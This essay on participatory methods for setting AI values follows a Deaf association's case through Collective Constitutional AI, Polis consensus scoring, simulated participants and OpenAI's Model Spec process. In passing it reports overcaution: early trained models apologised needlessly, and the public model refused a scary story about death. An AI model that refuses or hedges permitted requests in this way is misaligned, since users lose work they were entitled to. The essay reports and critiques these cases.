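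Participants need some preparation. Raman (2024), in *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, argues that people unfamiliar with AI contribute less to its design. The CALMA pilot offers some support for this claim. At first, participants labelled parts of the chatbot's answers "summary" or "conclusion", which described the text but not any values. Their labels became more useful as the researchers improved the training.

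The introduction may also teach people what to complain about. In *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025), the facilitator gave a ten-minute talk on hype, algorithmic bias and "ethics-washing", and balanced it with a chatbot that a South African civil society organisation had designed with participants. Someone who has just heard about algorithmic bias will probably look for it. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes introductions with both good and bad examples of AI, but acknowledges that the researchers still decided what people heard. CALMA taught its method with examples from an unrelated subject, which seems a better way to avoid suggesting answers.

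Researchers could measure the effect of an introduction. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), young people looked for faults in three AI systems, had a 15-minute lesson on fairness, and then tried the same systems again. Comparing the two attempts shows whether their approach changed, although practice alone might change it. The Deaf association could instead give half its groups the developer's introduction and the other half its own. If the groups then asked for very different rules, the association and the developer would know that the introduction had partly shaped their requests.

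### Showing people harmful material

Researchers usually have to show people offensive answers to find out where an answer becomes offensive. The people best able to judge these answers may also be the ones most hurt by them. For example, a Deaf adult might have to read several versions of the advice that led to her childhood operations and then explain to strangers what is wrong with it.

As precautions, Bergman and colleagues put content warnings throughout the survey, made its questions about the dialogues optional and told participants they could leave. They rewrote excessively toxic passages where they could do so without losing the theme, and ended each session with time to reflect. They accept that avoiding toxic material probably left gaps in the rules. The choice was sensible, because participants could discuss a veiled insult without reading the worst things a chatbot might say,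 but it makes the rules weaker evidence about severe abuse.

The association could make some of these choices itself. It could look through the dialogues first and remove those its members don't need to see, let people write their comments at home, or have a few volunteers review the worst material with a counsellor who signs. These measures would not remove the burden entirely, so the agreement should also let members skip any dialogue without losing their fee.

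### Replacing people with simulations

Some researchers propose avoiding these problems by having a language model answer as members of a group would. Simulated participants cost little and feel no distress. They are also available every time the developer revises its specification, even if the association's delegates are worn out by then.

The best evidence for interviews comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised with newer models. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to a long-running survey of social attitudes. With only demographic details, it was right 60.4 per cent of the time, barely better than giving everyone the most common answer (59.3 per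 cent). With the interviews and other survey answers, it was right 72.8 per cent of the time. When participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

The simulation worked well only once it had detailed answers from the person. Interviews alone brought it to 69.4 per cent, and survey answers alone to 69.3. A developer that can collect that much from a Deaf signer could ask her about the chatbot directly. The simulation would save effort on later questions, but she may never have agreed to answer those.

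Simulations built from less information do much worse, even with recent models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and compared the simulated answers on eight policy questions with national surveys. The main model's estimates of support for a policy within a demographic group were off by 29 percentage points on average. When the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

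Jang and colleagues also simulated a real deliberation from 2017 about whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing them rose from 57.0 to 59.2 per cent. In all six models, the simulated panels ended with a majority against finishing them. In the other simulated debates, participants often changed their minds, but in five of the six models they ended up with nearly the same positions when they could not see what the others had said. Much of the change therefore did not depend on the discussion, although the transcripts looked like deliberation.

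Matching a population's overall answers would still not be enough. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, asked whether each real person had a simulated counterpart with a similar set of answers. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one and took the 95th percentile, d₉₅, which reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst. They then divided it by the same distance among real people:

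coverage gap = d₉₅(real to simulated) / d₉₅(real to real)

A value of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as another real sample would. On two American surveys, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 in the main tests. A crude method that picked each answer at random from the real distribution for that question did better, scoring 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. However, it had the advantage of using the real answers, and most of the models were small. Stronger models came closer to it or beat it in some tests, but none beat a statistical model that also captured how answers to different questions correlate. The people whom a simulation covers worst might include the signer who loves her implant, and the association's delegates need to hear her view.

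Language models can also misrepresent small groups by answering as outsiders imagine them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. In 18 of 24 comparisons on a question about living with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to other people's imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision. Wang and colleagues explain that training text rarely identifies its author, and that outsiders write much of the text that names a group. Newer models may do better, but hearing people probably wrote most of the text about deafness in a model's training data.

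Much of the research does not address small groups. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used simulated people and found that 27 targeted a "general population".

Better models could eventually overcome the objections about accuracy, but *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) raises one that would remain: inclusion means giving people influence over development and a way to seek redress. A perfect prediction of what the association's members would say might improve the chatbot's answers, but it would give the members no power over the developer.

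Simulations are easier to justify as preparation for meetings with real people. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers practised interviews on simulated participants. They found gaps in their questions and reconsidered whom they should be talking to, but warned that a fluent simulated answer can hide a weak question. Jang and colleagues suggest that simulations might also list arguments for people to examine, though they have not yet tested this. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified where taking part would expose people to distressing material. The developer could therefore test its dialogues on simulated parents and discard the confusing ones before asking Deaf people to read any.

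## Turning statements into rules for training

However a developer gathers people's views, someone then has to turn them into text that can train a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) did this with the views of about a thousand Americans and published the votes and code. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. An outsider can use this detailed record to see where a small group's views might drop out between the vote and the training.

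### From 1,127 statements to 275

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race, and the sample was not matched on disability either.

Two screening questions limited participation to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, many people submitted off-topic or meaningless text. Huang and colleagues did not expect the screen to bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it with friends or family. The sample therefore represented Americans who were already following AI and left out people who may be affected by chatbots but take no interest in them.

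Participants voted using Polis, an open-source online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The instructions told them they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The researchers trained an experimental model on the results, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude at the time.

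The researchers started the voting with 21 "seed" statements as examples. At least nine of them reappear in the finished constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, though the researchers thought the seeds made little difference to the outcome because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. Participants might have proposed some of the nine anyway, such as the one against racist and sexist remarks. The researchers had tagged eight of the seeds as potentially controversial, and none of those reached the constitution intact.

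Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and kept 275, about a quarter. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, statements about the product's capabilities, and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, CIP also removed a proposal to bar people with criminal records from using the product.

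Under these criteria, CIP would probably also have removed a complaint about hospitals that use chatbots instead of sign language interpreters. Removing it is defensible if the only task is to write rules for a model's answers. But the person who complained would never know whether anyone responsible for selling to hospitals had read it. A developer could log such statements and send them to the staff who can act on them.

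### How Polis finds groups and scores statements

The researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, a score that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Polis*. If they had ranked by overall approval, a large faction could have outvoted a smaller one every time.

Polis begins by sorting participants according to how they vote. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. This gives every participant a position on a flat map. A second method, k-means clustering, then divides the map into groups of people who are close together. In this case Polis found two groups. The score for a statement s multiplies its estimated approval rates across the groups g:

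GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all groups g

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, because only agreement counts towards P.

The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, designed the score so that even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well. This works only if Polis identifies the group. The map reflects the largest differences across all the statements, so people who differ from others on only two or three statements will usually still be placed near them.

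The number of groups also depends on technical choices. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that Polis considers between two and five groups. In 33 of the conversations, the study's recalculation produced more groups than Polis had reported, and in nine it produced fewer. The sizes of the two groups in the 2023 exercise are also uncertain. The published figure shows 708 and 386 people, which adds up to 1,094 rather than 1,002. Anthropic says its version of the figure uses raw data from before the team removed invalid participants, which probably accounts for the difference.

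To decide how many statements to keep, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. They then took public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until these also contained 95 ideas. This set the effective threshold at 0.723. Matching the number of ideas made the experiment less risky and the comparison fairer. But it also meant that nobody chose 0.723 as a reasonable standard of agreement, and less popular statements would have qualified if Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas.

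To meet the threshold, a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent approval in each. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the moderated statements fell short.

### How a small group can lose

Suppose Polis divides 1,002 participants into groups of 700 and 302, and everyone votes on every statement. One statement reads, "The AI should treat deafness as a medical problem to be fixed." In the larger group, 90 per cent agree. The smaller group includes 20 Deaf participants, who all object, while 90 per cent of its other 282 members agree. That makes about 254 agreements out of 302, or 84 per cent, and the score is:

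0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756

The statement passes even though every Deaf participant rejected it. Stopping it would have taken at least 33 Deaf objectors in the smaller group, or 76 if Polis had put the Deaf participants in the larger group.

Polis adds a few imaginary votes to each group so that small numbers don't produce extreme estimates. If it had counted the 20 Deaf participants as their own group and added one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, the group's approval would have been 1/22, or about 0.045, and the score would have fallen to about 0.04.

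Treating Deaf participants as a separate group would give them something close to a veto, but it would not help them get a statement adopted, even one they need and nobody opposes. Suppose another statement reads, "The AI should present signed languages as full languages." All 20 Deaf participants agree, as do 80 per cent of everyone else, and the rest pass because they know nothing about the subject. With two groups, the statement scores 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.65 and fails. With the Deaf participants as a third group, it scores only 0.61, because multiplying by another approval rate below 1 lowers the result.

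The real votes were also much sparser than in this example. Participants cast about 38 votes each on 275 statements, so a typical participant would have seen about one statement in seven. (The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.) Only about three of the 20 Deaf participants would have voted on any given statement, although the exact number depends on how Polis chose which statements to show them.

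Huang and colleagues also measured how divisive each statement was. They took the gap between the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed, and subtracted it from 1, so 0 means everyone took the same side and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, and they concluded that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. That may be true of the sample as a whole, but the statement about fixing deafness would score 0.24, slightly less divisive than the median, even if everyone who did not agree with it disagreed.

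### Merging and rewording

Next, two people independently split the statements into separate ideas, and three people merged the duplicates. Both teams settled their differences by consensus. Three statements about disability became one, which asks that the AI be "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

Merging duplicate statements reduces an idea's influence, because Constitutional AI draws its principles at random and an idea that appears three times affects three times as many comparisons. After merging, the disability principle would have come up in about one comparison in 75, often for a prompt that had nothing to do with disability. The researchers did not want an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it independently. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and said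 it was unsure it had made the right choice.

Merging can also lose part of an idea. One participant wanted the AI to provide "facts, and all possible solutions to questions". The researchers combined this with two statements about accuracy, and the merged version kept the facts but dropped the request for all possible solutions. A hearing parent who asks about a deaf child may need the missing part, because one possible solution is for the parent to learn to sign. Another principle, about acknowledging more than one correct answer, preserves some of the idea, but nobody asked the participant whether it was enough.

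Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers. One participant had written "Never sexually harass", which CIP turned into a full sentence during moderation. In the finished constitution, this became an instruction for the judging model to choose the answer "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The rewording changed a prohibition into a ranking, in which one answer wins even if both are bad. It also shifted the focus from what the AI does to how users see its answer. Anthropic had considered inserting people's statements unchanged into a standard instruction, but preferred to keep the style of a constitution that it knew would work.

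Some principles are so vague that their meaning depends mostly on how the judging model interprets them. Under the public constitution, the model should prefer the answer that has "the most good qualities" and, elsewhere, the one that is "most worthwhile". In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) point out that applying the first principle can require a value judgement, which takes power to set norms away from the public.

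Another principle is to prefer the "least scary" answer. When someone asked the finished model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The person who proposed the principle may have been worried about machines that frighten people, not about scary stories. A participant who saw the reworded principle alongside this refusal could have told the researchers whether the principle was meant to cover stories.

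### What the trained model did

Huang and colleagues trained two small models in the same way, one on the 75 public principles and the other on Anthropic's 58. The two texts shared about half of their concepts. The public text emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The first versions of both models were irritatingly apologetic. One replied to "hey" by saying that its earlier responses had been inappropriate and harmful. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data about harmlessness. Anthropic said the weighting mattered far more than it had expected, but participants had no vote on it. The company also thought that training both models on the same prompts had probably been a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

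The finished models performed almost equally well on most of the tests.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score, borrowed from chess, summarises how often raters preferred one model to another. The harmlessness result is hard to interpret because the paper discusses harmlessness in its text but labels the same row "harmfulness" in its table. The paper also describes the difference as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. If the score measures harmlessness, raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. The difference is small either way, since a 22-point gap means raters would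 choose the higher-scoring model about 53 per cent of the time.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test with questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether each model relied on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with an especially large drop for disability. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But BBQ does not test what a chatbot says to a parent about cochlear implants. The comparison also involved only one finished model of each kind, so it does not show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

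On a test based on opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their views.

### The statement on marginalised communities

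The seed statement "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" is not among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data, lists it among the 20 statements that drew the most disagreement, along with a seed about correcting historical injustices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the two opinion groups strongly disagreed about the statement on marginalized communities.

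This doesn't show that participants were hostile to marginalised people. Some may have thought that "prioritize" meant giving everyone else worse answers. The constitution they produced asks the model to accept people of different races, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, and to accommodate people with disabilities. Participants broadly supported equal treatment and accommodation but could not agree on giving marginalised people priority.

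That outcome is of limited use to the Deaf association. The disability principle could encourage a chatbot to offer captions or plain language, but it doesn't mention signed languages. A model could follow it fully and still describe signing as a fallback for when an implant fails.

Leaving out a disputed statement also affects how the model behaves, because the model then relies on its other training. Two other seed statements, one favouring the common good over individual rights and one favouring individual liberty over collective welfare, also failed for lack of consensus. The model still has to answer questions that involve both individual freedoms and the common good, but without guidance from the public on how to balance them.

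### Is this majority rule?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern the model even for users who reject them. But CIP says that group-aware consensus prevents the tyranny of the majority.

CIP is right about large factions. In the constructed example, the group of 302 could have blocked a statement that all 700 others supported if fewer than about 72 per cent of the 302 agreed with it. An ordinary vote gives a minority much less protection. But the objection holds for the 20 Deaf participants, whose votes have little effect on the average of the larger group they are counted in. The researchers had good reasons for not analysing the results by demographic group. They wanted to protect privacy and avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. As a result, the published analysis cannot show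 whether anything like this happened to a real minority.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises one alternative, which is to let people set the values of the AI they use. This would work well for a Deaf adult who asks a chatbot about her own life, but it would not help a deaf infant whose hearing parents choose the settings.

Another approach is to change what voters know about themselves. Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* describes experiments based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. They were more likely to choose principles that favour the worst off. A developer could ask participants to vote as though they might turn out to be deaf. This might make the statement on marginalised communities more popular, but a hearing person who imagines being deaf may still imagine wanting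 a cure.

### Groups defined in advance

A more direct remedy is to decide before the vote which groups must agree. Konya and colleagues did this in a project on how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health. They worked with about 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts. Instead of multiplying approval rates, they scored a statement by its approval in the least supportive group:

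score(s) = the lowest value of P(agree | g, s) across all groups g

Using a statement's lowest approval rate across the groups avoids a flaw in group-aware consensus, which falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 85 per cent approval in every group scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five. Its lowest approval rate is 85 per cent in both cases.

Konya and colleagues defined groups by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, political party, income and attitudes to AI, but not disability. Whoever draws up such a list chooses which groups to include, so the Deaf association would need a say in it before voting began.

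A developer would also need enough voters from each group. The project kept a statement only if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every group. Suppose 70 per cent of all Deaf signers support a statement. A random sample of 20 signers would fall short of 66 per cent about 39 per cent of the time. A developer that gives small groups a veto therefore has to recruit more of their members, or it will reject many statements that those groups support.

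### Reserved topics

Even with well-chosen groups, the statement about signed languages could fail because other people didn't care about it. The developer could prevent this by reserving some topics for the community they mainly concern. Deaf participants, or delegates from the association, would decide how the constitution describes signed languages, and the general public would vote on everything else.

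The word for deafness seems a good candidate for such a list, but whether to mention signing to every parent also concerns people outside the community. In mixed cases like that, the developer could count how many people object to a statement instead of how many fail to agree with it. It might adopt a statement if at least 85 per cent of the affected group approve and no more than a quarter of any other group disagree. It would then adopt the statement about signed languages, because the people who knew nothing about it passed rather than disagreed, and reject the statement about fixing deafness. Polis already records passes separately from disagreements, so the developer would not have to ask participants anything new. This rule gives an affected group a good deal of power over matters that others ignore, so the developer should publish the results and let people object later.

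### Approval of the final wording

Participants in the 2023 exercise never voted on the merged and reworded principles. Konya and colleagues came closer to having participants approve the reworded text. GPT-4 drafted general objectives from popular public statements, experts refined the drafts, and about 300 members of the public voted on the new wording. Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96 to 98 per cent overall, and from 92 to 96 per cent in the least supportive group.

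The figures are this high partly because the objectives were so general. The public voted on the outcomes and values it wanted, and experts then wrote the specific rules for the model. The work was divided this way because a member of the public may want a user in crisis to survive but be wrong about which reply would help. This division makes sense for questions with a factual answer, like how often an implant works, but less so when people disagree about who the experts are. Surgeons can predict a child's hearing, but Deaf adults may know more about what it is like to grow up without a language one can fully understand. If experts write the rules, some of the association's delegates should be among them.

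Approval should also cover what the rule does. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour. A developer could return each principle to the people who proposed it, with a few pairs of answers and the judging model's choice in each pair. The person who proposed "least scary" might have seen the ghost story and asked for an exception.

A team at the University of Washington goes further and starts with cases instead of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the researchers took legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which details, such as the age of the people involved, would change their view of a good answer. They then used a language model to vary those details, and members of the public judged both the cases and possible answers. The team had not yet used the cases to train a model when the essay was written, but the method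 suits the Deaf association's problem, because its members may agree more easily on what to tell a parent whose child has just been diagnosed than on a definition of "balanced".

### Whether models follow the principles

A principle may not change a model's answers, even if a community wrote and approved it. The 2023 evaluation did not directly test whether the public model followed its constitution. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested this for Anthropic's 58 principles, using a small open model, Llama-3-8B.

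They trained one version of the model on the principles and compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of a baseline version. For each principle, another copy of Llama chose the answer that followed it better. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the training had made no difference.

Across all the principles, the trained model won only 45.5 per cent of the time. It did best on being less threatening or aggressive (62.7 per cent) and on not posing as a medical authority (62.0 per cent). It did much worse on recognising a right to equality and fair treatment (28.7 per cent) and on putting humanity's good before its own interests (24.7 per cent). It generally followed specific rules about what to avoid better than broad rules about what to promote.

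This is awkward for public constitutions, since more than half of the principles in the 2023 one describe desired behaviour. In a separate test, Kyrychenko and colleagues had a model choose between two answers and found that the odds of it picking the one people preferred were 27 per cent higher under a positively worded principle than under a negatively worded one. The wording that best captures what people want may therefore be harder to train into a model. The Deaf association could write its rule both ways, asking the chatbot to present signing as a reasonable choice and never to describe it as a last resort.

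The study also found that 15 of the 58 principles worked about as well as the full set. The researchers chose the 15 with a statistical method that keeps principles whose effects are well connected to those of other principles. Developers may like shorter constitutions, but this method could easily discard a principle about one small community, because it would seldom affect the same answers as any other principle.

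These results are weak evidence of how well today's models follow instructions. Llama-3-8B is small and old, the researchers used a simplified training method, and all the training conversations came from a dataset about harmlessness. The judge was also a small model, although it chose correctly in 90 per cent of test cases. Kutasov, Gaebler and their colleagues have since run training experiments based on Claude's constitution. Their results are more encouraging, but they concern broad patterns of behaviour, whereas a principle about signed languages would apply to very few conversations.

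The association could ask for Deaf adults, rather than another language model, to judge a blind comparison of the model trained with and without its principle. With 300 pairs of answers to parents' questions, the version trained with the principle would rarely win more than 56 per cent by chance alone. If it won no more than that, the association would have good reason to ask for more training examples or a higher weight for the principle.

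## Who decides which input changes a developer's specification

The Deaf association can ask for more training examples or a higher weight, but the developer can say no, and could also have left the association's principle out of the specification. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one developer makes such decisions. The company surveyed about 1,000 people, compared their views with its Model Spec, and revised some of the text where the two differed.

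### Comparing people's views with the Model Spec

The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their native language. OpenAI showed each person five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, with four possible responses to each, and did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Participants ranked the responses, gave their reasons and rated a list of criteria for a good response, to which they could add their own.

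OpenAI chose the requests. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data, reports that they covered a dozen parts of the Spec, including those on fairness, empathy and erotica. This let OpenAI compare people's views with particular rules, but it gave participants little chance to raise a subject the Spec did not cover. Each participant also reviewed at most 20 of the nearly 1,000 requests that remained after the researchers had removed the unusable ones. If OpenAI assigned them at random, a Deaf signer who reviewed 20 had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any particular request, such as one about cochlear implants.

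To find out where participants disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to what the Spec seemed to require. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

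Eighty per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because random rankings would agree half the time if OpenAI counted pairs of responses, as Hitzig and colleagues did in later tests. Four responses make six pairs, so a typical participant would have disagreed with the ranker about roughly one pair per request.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement barely fell, the 80 per cent figure would be poor evidence that the public supports the document.

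### From a disagreement to a proposed rule

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model examined cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, read the participants' reasons and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the responses again under the changed text, and OpenAI selected the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI tried giving the model large batches of conversations, to spot broad patterns, and one conversation at a time, to consider subtler points. Both versions produced many of the same proposals.

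The ranker has a great deal of influence because its rankings determine both where a disagreement exists and whether a proposal has resolved it. A different model might interpret the same sentence differently, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results could change with the model it uses.

In the other procedure, a researcher read participants' views and then proposed changes. A reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or did not address each change. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated procedure had missed. OpenAI thinks this approach will not work well with many more participants because somebody has to read what they write.

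Both procedures infer general rules from people's views about single conversations. A participant who preferred the answer that referred a hearing parent to a specialist might have valued the referral, or might have found the other three answers too long. OpenAI concedes that this inference "is not an exact science" and that the only way to find out what people meant would be to ask them about the proposed rule and its effects. It did not ask the participants about its final proposals.

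OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy and practical limits, such as whether the model could reliably infer a user's intent. They also considered risks that the survey could not reveal, including the risk that a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation possible.

OpenAI said that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority. The highest are "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Guidelines are the lowest, and the model can set them aside when the context suggests that a user wants something else. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

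Public input is therefore most likely to change the rules that are easiest to override, which would probably include the association's sentence about signing.

### What OpenAI adopted and rejected

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and explicitly applies to any political topic. The new wording appears in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025.

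This change was modest because it clarified what the model could already write and left the prohibition on targeted manipulation in place. But it was made to a root-level section, so public input can affect the highest rules.

OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both report that OpenAI did not adopt two of the more ambitious proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle, but postponed the change because it needed more research and product work to do this responsibly. The October 2025 Spec still contained both restrictions.

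There is a good reason to refuse tailored political content, but participants could easily have missed it. In one example in the Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments and relevant facts, but not tailor the persuasion to him. If it did, anyone could get content tailored to manipulate another person by pretending to be that person. A participant who saw only the father's request might reasonably have ranked the tailored answer first.

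The reason for postponing erotica was less informative, because it did not specify which safeguards were missing or how anyone would know when they were ready. OpenAI had already recorded support for a "grown-up mode" from users and businesses after it released the first Spec in May 2024. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. The company delayed it twice and in March 2026 shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisors and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The objections may have been sound, but they came from people who could make OpenAI's management reconsider in a way that survey participants could not.

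The exercise's other effects are harder to trace. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit it with "several other improvements" in the update of 12 September 2025 but do not list them. The October version tells the model to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent and includes an example in which it criticises conversion therapy as unscientific. Both fit what participants wanted. But mental health experts were also advising OpenAI that autumn on how its models should respond to distress, so the similarity does not show that the survey caused either passage.

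The same October update added a root-level section that discourages the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described higher-level rules as less open to public proposals. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) credits to expert guidance and developmental science. High-level rules can evidently change quickly when the company sees a safety reason. A community that wants to change one would probably do better to present evidence of harm than evidence of wide support.

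### Who approves changes at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described in more detail how it updates the Spec. Anyone who works there can comment or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and people from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications teams also give input. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Updates usually begin with public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in its policies, or new products and capabilities.

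This is more open than leaving everything to a few executives, and different teams may catch each other's mistakes. OpenAI reports that staff can often reach consensus once they write down exactly what they would give up with each option. Similarly, the association's disagreement with the medical advisers might narrow considerably if both sides had to write the chatbot's reply to the same parent.

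However, OpenAI calls the process internal, and the approvers come from its own departments. An outside proposal needs someone at the company to take it up. If the people who handle hospital sales object to the association's sentence, they can argue against it at a meeting that no Deaf delegate attends, and the association may never learn that they objected.

### Could OpenAI have gone back to the participants?

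In February 2025, OpenAI described pilots in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and possible rules, and said that early results had led to some changes in the Spec. It could have asked people to review its final proposals in August too.

Hitzig and colleagues were also able to bring back 685 of the original participants for a follow-up study, and they recruited 297 new ones. Both groups ranked new responses to test whether the criteria collected in the first study could predict people's preferences. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60 per cent of comparisons by individual participants. When the researchers combined participants' rankings into one ranking for each request, the scores ordered about 75 per cent of pairs correctly. The second figure is higher partly because combining the rankings hides some of the disagreement between people.

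The follow-up did preserve more of what participants had said. The researchers published around 15,000 criteria in a version called CoVal-full, which keeps contradictory views side by side. To score a response, they added up the criteria it met, each with this weight:

contribution = average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it)

Ratings ran from −10, for something the model should avoid, to 10. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average would contribute 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person added and rated at 10. A Deaf participant could therefore affect the score even if nobody else had thought of her point, but an eccentric participant would have the same influence.

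A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each request. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of a man to several wives, in rural Senegal. The full list included a criterion asking for relevant Islamic context and another asking the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The short list kept criteria asking for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but dropped the one asking for Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer that tested its model only on the short list would not notice when an answer lacked Islamic context, which a Senegalese Muslim might consider the most important omission.

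Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as participants' views rather than OpenAI's, and offer them for examining disagreements and measuring how models behave. The criteria are useful to outside researchers, but they don't oblige OpenAI to change the Spec when its models score badly.

### Anthropic's disability principle and its later conversations

Anthropic once added a principle from the public to a commercial model. In the model card for Claude 3, a technical report released with the model in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. It credited the principle to the public vote it had held with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023.

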